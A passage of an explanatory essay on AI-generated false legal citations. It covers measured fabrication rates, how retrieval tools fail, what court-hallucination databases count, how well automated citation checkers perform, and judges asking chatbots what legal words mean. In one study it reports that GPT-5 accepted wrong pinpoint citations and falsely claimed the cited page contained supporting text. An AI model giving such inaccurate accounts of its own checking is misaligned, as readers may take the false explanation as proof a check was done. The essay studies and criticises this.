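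A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if the name did not match the volume and page. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", but that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A difference that large between the last two would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.001).

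Liu and colleagues call these rates a lower bound because they did not check whether the real cases supported the claims. GPT-3.5 had mostly cited landmark cases. Half of the cases it cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate even though, by the argument about rare facts, citing less famous cases should lead to more errors. Something else must have improved between the two generations, such as how much case law the model had learned or how readily it left out a citation.

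Newer models also wrote more citations per document, and a single false one can discredit a brief. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ chance of containing at least one false citation. This chance is about 22% at GPT-4o's rate of 1.23% and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%.

However, false citations probably don't occur independently. Cases on an obscure subject are all likely to be rare in the training text. A model also writes each citation as a continuation of the text so far, so one invented case may lead to another. Suppose half of all briefs are on familiar subjects and contain no false citations, and each citation in the other half has a 13.14% chance of being false. The average would still be 6.57%, or 1.3 false citations per brief, but only about 47% of briefs would contain any, and those briefs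 would contain more false citations on average. *Mata*, where one filing cited at least six invented cases, looks more like this pattern.

The experiment stops at GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai law, gives some idea of how newer models perform. When answering from memory, the best models almost never cited a law or section that did not exist, but others often did. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with additional legal training invented 11.1%. Across all models, about four in five invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

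Thai statutes are probably an easier test than American case law. A country's statutes are limited in number and repeated in many documents, whereas CourtListener alone can match more than 18 million citations, according to Hicks. *NitiBench+* also counted only citations to sections that do not exist, so it would have missed citations to real sections on the wrong subject.

All such rates depend on the database used to check the citations, because a real case that is missing from it looks invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked identical text from four systems against two versions of a database built from the same national register of court decisions. The share of citations that appeared to be fabricated was 15–21% with the first version and 0.1–1.1% with the second, built ten weeks later. The ranking of the systems also changed. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk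 by using Westlaw as well as CourtListener, but a surprising rate measured against a less complete database deserves suspicion.

### What happens when a model can search

Retrieval addresses the main cause of fabrication by letting the model copy a citation from a document it has been given instead of reconstructing one from memory. A typical legal research tool first turns the user's question into a search. The search may match keywords or convert text into lists of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The tool ranks the passages in its database by similarity and puts the top few into the prompt with the question. The model then answers from this prompt.

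The software can restrict links to documents in the database, so that every linked case exists. LexisNexis promised something similar in 2024 when it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Even with this restriction, a linked case may not support the sentence beside it.

A tool that searches a legal database may retrieve the wrong document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains that similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance, since a passage may come from the wrong state or decade. In one of the study's examples, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

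The search may also be incomplete, as when Claude Fable 5 opened only the top ten results of each search for comments on the environmental-review regulations. Ho and Martin explain that if the agent searched for "law professors" but not for "Sierra Club", it might miss an objection that only the Sierra Club had raised. The resulting memorandum could omit that objection even if every citation in it were correct.

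A model may misread a document even when it has the right one. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may also follow its training over the retrieved text if it has learned from far more text supporting a different rule. This could explain why Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* after the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022, since lawyers had been writing about it for thirty years.

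Several of these failures can occur in one answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case, probably because of the name "Luther". It attributed the opinion to the fictional judge and then implied that a Judge Ellis had written it, when the author was Judge Brinkema.

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In *NitiBench+*, 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented citations at or near 0% of the time when given a search tool. Several small models rarely or never searched, and some of those invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

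The database itself can contain a false source. Judge Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata* as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's full text and added links from its citations to other cases. Both companies removed the text within days. A research tool that searched either database during that time could have found the invented opinion and cited it with a working link.

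Lawyers may also receive AI output without asking for it. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

### How well legal research tools perform

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial legal tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions, using a method they had fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported a claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4,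 which had no legal database to search.

The resulting range of 17% to 33% measures the share of answers with any of several defects, so it is not comparable with the 6.57% of citations that Liu and colleagues found to be false. Lawyers and judges still often quote the range, sometimes as if it were a rate of invented cases. Lexis+ AI gave complete and correct answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

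The companies disputed the findings, and the study is now out of date. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* praises it but calls people who cite it against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because today's tools are much better. It considers the claim that current tools never hallucinate just as foolish, and shows that most vendors have quietly dropped such language. LexisNexis, for instance, changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post. The study's numbers are of little use for judging current products, but its explanation of how retrieval fails does not depend on the version tested.

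An October 2025 test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, was more favourable. Lawyers and four AI products answered 210 research questions, and graders did not know who had written which answer. Legal Tech Monitor reports that the lawyers' answers were 71% accurate. ChatGPT scored 80%, and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 79% and 81%. For citing suitable authority, the specialised products scored 76% and ChatGPT 70%. Scores fell by an average of 11 points on questions involving the law of several states.

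This is good evidence that AI tools can match lawyers on ordinary research questions, but a product that is 80% accurate still gets one answer in five wrong. The lawyers also did better on about a third of the question types, particularly those requiring them to reconcile conflicting cases. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools judges use most, chose not to take part.

*United States v. Farris* shows that a newer tool can contribute to errors. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati found that a lawyer had filed briefs prepared with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, apparently after August 2025. All the authorities were real, but the briefs contained "false quotations and misleading legal arguments", as LLRX quotes the court. Confirming only that each case existed would not have revealed these problems. The lawyer had relied on staff to check the output. One case cannot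 establish how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, but it shows that access to a good database does not rule them out.

In several tests, Ho and Martin found that legal products usually did worse than general-purpose models. When they asked Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Survey to list all the crimes in federal statutes, it found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In another test, on state unemployment insurance laws, the Westlaw and Lexis tools did worse than a standard retrieval system on a score that penalises both omissions and false hits.

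In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked for a comparison of ten states' open meeting laws, which require public bodies to deliberate in public. Westlaw's tool analysed a municipal pension law for Pennsylvania, gave no answer for Tennessee and drew on the election code for Texas. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, including missing Tennessee's penalties, but was more accurate and complete on at least seven of the states. This was a single query, and Ho, who also helped write the 2024 study, directs the Stanford laboratory behind STARA, a competing research system. Independent tests would be better evidence, but Ho and Martin say that both companies have declined to take part in other such comparisons.

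STARA, an example of good retrieval, records each provision's place in the code, its cross-references and the definitions that apply to it before searching. It recovered 93% of Justice Breyer's list, but Ho and Martin could measure the missing 7% only because the list already existed. Nobody has such a list for a new question, and an omission leaves no false citation for a reader to find.

Better models still make subtle errors. Hicks describes new research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models wrote briefs and could search CourtListener in part of the test. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points that the client did not need to give up.

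### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a serious problem. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin does not think this is many, "all things considered".

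The count of documented cases doesn't measure the error rate of AI-written briefs, though people often treat it as an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written brief, and many involved no brief at all. The 955 include only the errors that somebody caught.

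Charlotin generally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. The count, *C*, can be written as

*C* = *N* × *a* × *f* × *d* × *w*

where *N* is the number of filings and *a* is the share written with AI. The share of those that reach the court with false authority is *f*, which is the rate that people want to know. The share of these errors that someone detects is *d*, and *w* is the share of detected errors that a court describes in a decision Charlotin can find. The database gives only *C*.

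The last factor alone makes a visible difference. The UNC Law Library reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Charlotin's coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. That split may reflect who makes more mistakes, who uses AI without a legal database, and whose filings opponents check most closely.

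Detection depends heavily on the kind of error. An opponent can expose an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the brief. Suppose 10,000 filings contain false authority, people detect a fifth of them, and courts write about half of those. The database will list 1,000. If the errors become subtler and people detect only a tenth, it will list 500, although the number of filings with false authority is the same.

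In February 2026 the federal appeals court in New Orleans observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). When Demir consulted the database in the autumn, 933 of its 2,203 entries involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

Langham (2026) gives 11 American cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July. Worldwide, the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 cases so far in the fourth. Robert writes that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

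Part of the decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared at the end of December, so Charlotin has added some 230 older cases since then. If cases from 2026 also come to light late, the figures for the most recent quarters will rise the most.

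## Checking whether a citation exists and supports the claim

A lawyer who cites *Nix v. Hedden*, 149 U.S. 304, 307 (1893), is claiming that the case exists, that the name and numbers belong to the same case, that any quotation is exact, that page 307 supports the lawyer's point, and that the Court held what the lawyer says it held. Any of these claims can be false when the earlier ones are true, and each usually takes longer to check than the one before.

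### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues listed five errors, based on real court filings, that match these claims. The easiest claim to check is whether a case exists. In a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and a search of a good database shows that no such case exists.

The next step is to check that the case name matches the reference. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. Someone who looks up the number will catch the mistake only if they compare the name of the case they find with the name in the brief.

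Checking a quotation requires the text of the opinion. A plaintiff suing the video game publisher Take-Two attributed the words "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to *Chambers v. NASCO*. The Supreme Court's decision does not contain those words, but it does concern a court's power to punish bad-faith conduct, so a judge who remembered the case might not have suspected the quotation.

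Checking a pinpoint citation takes longer, because somebody has to find the page and read it. In *Gametek v. Zynga*, a brief written before ChatGPT was released cited page 67 of a Supreme Court opinion when the right page was 68. That error was harmless, but a judge sent to the wrong part of a long opinion may never find the passage. An Ohio court warned a lawyer who gave no pinpoints that it would disregard citations that lacked them.

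The holding is often the hardest part of a citation to check, because confirming that a court did not say something can mean reading the whole opinion. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that the court in an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had emphasised that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real case, but the opinion does not address this point.

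A citation can pass all five checks even though a later court has overruled the case. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat earlier ones. The established citators require paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that the nonprofit Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is building a free one and testing it on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

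### How many errors automated checkers find

The crudest automated check is to ask a chatbot whether a citation is right. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models that had no database to search. The models were better at checking citations than at supplying them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 out of 100 at finding and correcting errors in the volume, reporter and page number, and 70 at judging whether a cited case was the right one. It scored below 7 when it had to supply the citations in a real opinion.

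The score of 70 may not mean much, because a model can evidently do well on this task without knowing much case law. A very small DeepSeek model scored 91 on it but almost zero at supplying citations from scratch.

A checker that can look cases up should be more useful. To test this, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them, for instance by changing a pinpoint citation to an earlier page or replacing a word in a quotation with a synonym. A language model wrote the other 300, each describing what a real case held. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

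They then tested several models as agents on 390 of the passages. Each agent could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search within them for particular words. Most had 30 steps per passage. The table gives recall, the share of real errors that a checker flags, for three of the systems.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
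| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Quotation is not exact | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Pinpoint page is wrong | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Holding is misstated | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The nonexistent cases were easier to spot than many real-world fabrications because the researchers gave them reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". But when an invented case has a real reporter, the citation often points to a different case. That makes it a mismatch, and GPT-5 also caught all the mismatches.

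GPT-5 found 84.4% of errors overall when it could use tools, compared with 58.2% when it judged the same passages without them. However, only 40.8% of the items it flagged with tools were actually wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found only 62.8% of errors, but 76.1% of the items it flagged were wrong.

Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's F1 score of 55.0%, while its conclusion gives the best model's score of 68.8%, which Claude Code achieved.

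Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but GPT-5 may be the better checker for some courts. For every 100 errors in the passages, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised roughly 120 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised roughly 20. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a judge may well prefer dismissing about 100 more false alarms to relying on about 21 more false citations.

Both systems would probably have lower precision on ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. If errors are rarer, a checker has fewer to find and more sound citations to flag by mistake.

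Long briefs are another problem. The longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, and GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on passages that typically contained two. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of these passages and often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed.

### Why page numbers are hard to look up

Pinpoint citations are hard to check partly because software often cannot access the cited page. American court opinions are in the public domain, but lawyers cite them by volume and page in printed reporters, many of them produced by a commercial publisher. Free Law Project's *Scanning America's Case Law* (2026) explains that for most of the country's history these books were available only through expensive subscriptions or in law libraries, if anyone had digitised them at all.

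The publisher, West, now part of Thomson Reuters, claimed rights in the 1980s to the arrangement of its volumes, including the page numbers. A federal appeals court sided with it in 1986, but another appeals court rejected the claim in 1998. Courts could also avoid the problem by numbering their own decisions and paragraphs, so that people could cite a case without West's books. Martin (2025), in *Open and Timely Public Access*, recounts that Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered such a plan but backed away after West organised fierce opposition.

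A case can also appear in several reporters, and the same passage has a different page number in each, as Vanderbilt Library explains. Commercial databases mark each reporter's page breaks with asterisks, which free copies often lack. In Liu and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

One brief in the study cited pages 608–09 of volume 130 of the *Supreme Court Reporter* for two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 found the opinion on CourtListener and confirmed that it contained both phrases, but that copy did not show the reporter's page numbers. The agent did not find other documents that gave the page until step 28 of 30.

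Gaps in a free database also cause false alarms. CourtListener could not match 2,854 of the 27,949 citations in the collected briefs, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis identifiers. The test passages included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code flagged about 11%, because it searched for the opinion's content when its search for the identifier failed, though this left the identifier itself unchecked.

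Paid citation checkers also have limits. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes one that gets cases from LexisNexis and other databases. If a case is proprietary to Westlaw, the user may have to upload a copy to complete the check.

People who represent themselves suffer most from this, because they are the least likely to have a subscription. Liu and colleagues note that the official federal records system charges by the page and that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query. Lewis & Clark Law Library recommends Harvard's free collection of scanned reporters for older cases, but the collection lacks recent ones. Free Law Project is scanning more volumes and using software to remove the publisher's additions before it puts the opinions online.

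Canada has a free nonprofit database, CanLII, that covers all its courts and is generally complete for cases since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII". It would be unfair for an American court to tell a self-represented litigant the same thing, because free access to case law is less complete in the United States.

### Mistaking a shared topic for support

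Better access would not solve the whole problem, because models often accept a wrong page even when they are given its text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a paragraph from a court opinion or brief with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation had no pinpoint. The models had to say whether the source supported the claim.

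Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, altered real citations in three ways and tested whether fourteen model configurations could detect the errors. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one, and 74% to 93% when the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion. When only the page number changed, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

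Two pages of the same opinion usually concern the same dispute and share much of their vocabulary. Models seem to mistake this overlap for support. In one example, a paragraph attributed the quotation "statements must be analyzed in context" to page 371 of a securities case instead of page 364. Page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and supplied a sentence about context that it wrongly said was on the page.

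In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a false claim that the page contained supporting text. For a busy reader, this is worse than no explanation, because the reader may take it as proof that the model checked.

Ordinary software should easily catch many of these errors. In 92% of the cases where the paragraph contained a quotation and GPT-5 missed the error, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A program that searches the page for those words would not be affected by the topic, though it would need to allow for ellipses, square brackets and scanning errors.

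Verma also told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject. Every model then caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. In court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 59% to 78%, while its false positive rate, the share of sound citations it wrongly flagged, tripled from 12% to 36%. The instructions made the models more likely to flag any citation, and only partly better at telling good citations from bad.

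Newer or larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 unless it reasoned at length first, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall and the lowest false positive rate. The latest models in the study predate GPT-6, so current models may do better.

A wrong pinpoint is often a minor error, because the case may support the claim on another page. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether models notice a more serious error, where the decision as a whole does not support the claim. The test used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them, which a language model wrote in the style lawyers use to explain a citation. A quarter of the claims were supported, half contradicted the decision, and the rest added something it did not mention.

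Seven models read each decision in full and classified the claims. The best, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It may have had an advantage, because it had also extracted the real examples on which the researchers patterned the claims. Together, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not mention. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted 49% of the claims that a decision did not mention.

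Models spot contradictions more easily than missing support because they can find a sentence that conflicts with the claim. When support is missing, the model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. For example, one decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law without describing the offence, and models frequently accepted a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident that injured somebody. The section does cover that offence, so a practising lawyer might have accepted the claim too, and some of the 15.4% is probably harmless. A more worrying result is that models caught, on average, only 72% of claims that added a precedent the decision never mentioned.

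Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote, since only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models. Their figures give limited support for a simple majority vote, which could do worse than the best single model. At least four models misjudged each of 158 claims (4.7%), while the best model got about 3% wrong.

### False alarms and missed errors in one brief

Suppose a law clerk uses GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning to check a brief with 40 citations, two of which point to the wrong page. In Verma's test on court opinions, this model had a recall of 59.8% and a false positive rate of 13.1%.

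On average, the checker will flag about five of the 38 sound citations (38 × 0.131) and about 1.2 of the two wrong ones (2 × 0.598), so only about one flag in five will mark an actual error. If it catches or misses each error independently, it will miss at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.598²).

With Verma's stricter instructions, the same model would raise about 7.4 false alarms and miss at least one error 46% of the time. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would raise 1.6 false alarms but miss at least one error 87% of the time.

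The results still give the clerk a good reason to start with the flagged citations. They are only weak grounds for ignoring the rest, because the chance that a citation is wrong falls from 5% before the check to about 2.4% among the 34 or so that GPT-5.4 does not flag.

These figures come from a test in which Verma created errors by changing page numbers, and some of the new pages may have supported the claim by chance. If so, the models' true recall is somewhat higher than measured. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the original citations may have been wrong, which would make the measured false positive rate too high.

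### What a human check adds and costs

Checking citations can take longer than the research itself. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers in Pompeii* (2026) calls this the verification paradox. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer cuts six hours of research to 30 minutes but then spends ten hours reading and correcting the citations. Another Above the Law column gives a guess of eight hours to check 25 citations, or about 19 minutes each.

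The clerk in the example would need about two hours to read the six flagged citations at 19 minutes each, and nearly 13 hours to read all 40. Reading only the flagged ones saves almost 11 hours but leaves a 64% chance that a wrong page goes undetected. If the clerk cannot accept that risk, the checker is mainly useful for deciding what to read first.

A faster tool would not shorten citation checking much, because most of the time goes into reading. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a free program that takes about eight minutes per document to check whether citations are authentic and support the text. The team tried it on 26 real filings that contained false citations, but the announcement does not include how many of those citations the program found or how many false alarms it raised.

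These tests leave out questions a careful lawyer would ask, such as whether the case binds this court, how closely its facts resemble the client's and whether later decisions have narrowed it. Verma's models only had to answer yes or no. Legal arguments often rely on analogy, so a page can support a claim without stating it.

Human checkers do not always agree. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge a small sample of the citations. Their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, and one analyst matched only 70% for briefs. In some of the mismatches, the altered citation may still have supported the claim. Verma did not measure how long the analysts took or compare their work with a model's, so the study does not show whether analysts or a model would be the better use of a court's money.

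Lawyers also miss errors that software finds easily. In briefs written before ChatGPT, GPT-5 found more than ten errors that had not been caught before filing, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and volume 624 for volume 642. A person reading for meaning can easily overlook two transposed digits. With a complete database, a court could rely largely on software to find missing cases, mismatched names and inexact quotations, and have its clerks spend their time reading the cited pages.

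## Asking a model what the words of a law or contract mean

A court can resolve most doubts about a citation by reading the cited case, but no single document can confirm a model's account of what "landscaping" means to ordinary people. The court can rely on that account only if it has good reason to trust asking a model as a method.

### Three cases in which judges asked a chatbot

James Snell, a contractor, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's yard and put a wooden cap around the edge of the pit. A girl later hurt her face, allegedly on the wood, and Snell wanted his insurer to pay for the lawsuit that followed. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it.

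In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" meant. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that Snell had ticked "no" when his insurance application asked whether he built playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the contract.

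Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the word "landscaping", on which he had spent "hours and hours (and hours)". Dictionaries had not helped. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) reports that one dictionary tied landscaping to natural features, which would exclude walkways and accent lights, while another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard.

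Newsom then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It defined the word as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", which matched his own understanding. When he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. He found the first answer more sensible than he had expected, but worried about accepting it just because he already agreed with it.

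A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court considered the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and give tying, binding and locking up as examples. The court held that pointing the gun was enough. Newsom joined the ruling but also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what the phrase meant, ten times each. The answers varied a little in wording but consistently described restraint as involving bodily contact or a physical device. If ordinary meaning alone had decided the case, the models' answers would have favoured the robber.

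In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned an animal cruelty conviction because the evidence was too weak to show that a dog left in a parked car on a hot day had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented because he thought the danger was common knowledge, and he cited an answer from ChatGPT in support. The majority doubted that a chatbot was a good proxy for what people commonly know. Judge John Howard wrote separately about how courts might use AI with care. Although the disagreement was about a fact rather than the meaning of a word, Deahl used the model much as Newsom had, as a stand-in for the ordinary person.

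### The case for asking a model

Newsom's main argument is that models draw on a wider range of language than a judge does. A judge knows the language of one upbringing and one profession, and most judges have spent decades reading what other lawyers write. Newsom describes a model's training text as ranging from Hemingway novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. Since models are trained to predict which words come next, they might be a good guide to how people generally use words. In *Deleon* he made a somewhat weaker claim, that models might play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools.

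Models are also cheap to use. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models were already good enough for many contract cases in which courts use more expensive methods. A tenant or small contractor can rarely afford a survey or a linguist, but can ask a chatbot for almost nothing.

A model can also help a judge check their intuition. People tend to assume that others read a text as they do, and a judge who thinks a word's meaning is obvious may not look any further. An unexpected answer from a model would give the judge a reason to reconsider, even if they end up rejecting that answer.

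Two other law professors, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, tried to make the method more rigorous. They asked a ChatGPT model many times whether things such as bicycles and golf carts were vehicles, and compared the spread of its answers with a survey of ordinary people. Some ways of asking produced answers that matched the survey much better than others. That is encouraging, but they needed the survey to identify which ways worked, and a court interpreting a new word would not have one.

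### Whether rewording the question changes the answer

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive published test. It used 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages his GPS device. The models had to say whether he was covered, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

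The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", had the model say whether it agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, inserted the word "not", or offered lettered options in either order. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a reliable model should have reached the same verdict every time.

The models gave the same verdict every time in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the best known of the models, did so for five of the 138 disputes. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" moved the share of verdicts in John's favour by 46 percentage points.

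Some models' verdicts hardly seemed to depend on the dispute. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, and three more did so in at least 127. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock, since an answer that never changes is still sometimes right.

The headline figure makes GPT-4 look worse than it was because it treats a case as consistent only if all nine phrasings produced the same verdict. Based on the published counts, an average of 7.4 of the nine phrasings produced the more common verdict. Some phrasings could also confuse people, such as the one asking whether they disagree that John is not covered. Four phrasings, including that one, produced about two-thirds of the minority verdicts. Without those four, the verdict was still unanimous in only a third of cases.

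The choice of models also limits the result. Apart from GPT-4, which dates from 2023, the models had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models are trained to predict. The experiment is strong evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about current commercial models that reason before they answer, because the researchers took each verdict from the probabilities for the first word of the answer.

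Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had earlier tested several models on five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article. He used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the text substantially, so some of the variation in the answers may have been justified.

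Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi measured how far the model's probabilities moved, but that a court would care how often the verdict changed. Using his figures for GPT-4.1, they calculated that the verdict changed in at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one dispute, at most 3.0% in another, and 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two disputes, it changed in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% of the paraphrases, which is close to chance.

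The recalculation strengthens their argument about easy disputes, but parties seldom litigate those. It also doesn't explain why Choi's two measures of the models' confidence disagree. In one dispute, the first measure implied that the verdict changed at least 28% of the time, while the second implied at most 3.5%. Until researchers know which measure to trust, neither side can rely heavily on a single number.

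In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined the examples that supporters of the method had published and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often changed the output enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare a single query to a survey of one person by an interviewer who improvises the questions. The comparison fits *Snell*, where Newsom reported a couple of questions. In *Deleon* he asked the question ten times in the same words, which shows how much the answer varies by chance but not how much it depends on the wording.

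Newer models do better. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar insurance disputes in 2026 and found its answers relatively stable across phrasings when it reasoned before answering. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, but still give some implausible answers when they must answer yes or no.

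The improvement is uneven. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote standard legal test questions as a calm or distressed layperson might ask them, and gave all the versions to three leading models. The models' sensitivity to the rewording ranged from almost none to significant. In one of their own tests, Arbel and Hoffman asked recent models who should win a contract dispute, first asking about one party and then about the other. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time, and otherwise the result depended on which party the question named.

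### How a party could choose the wording

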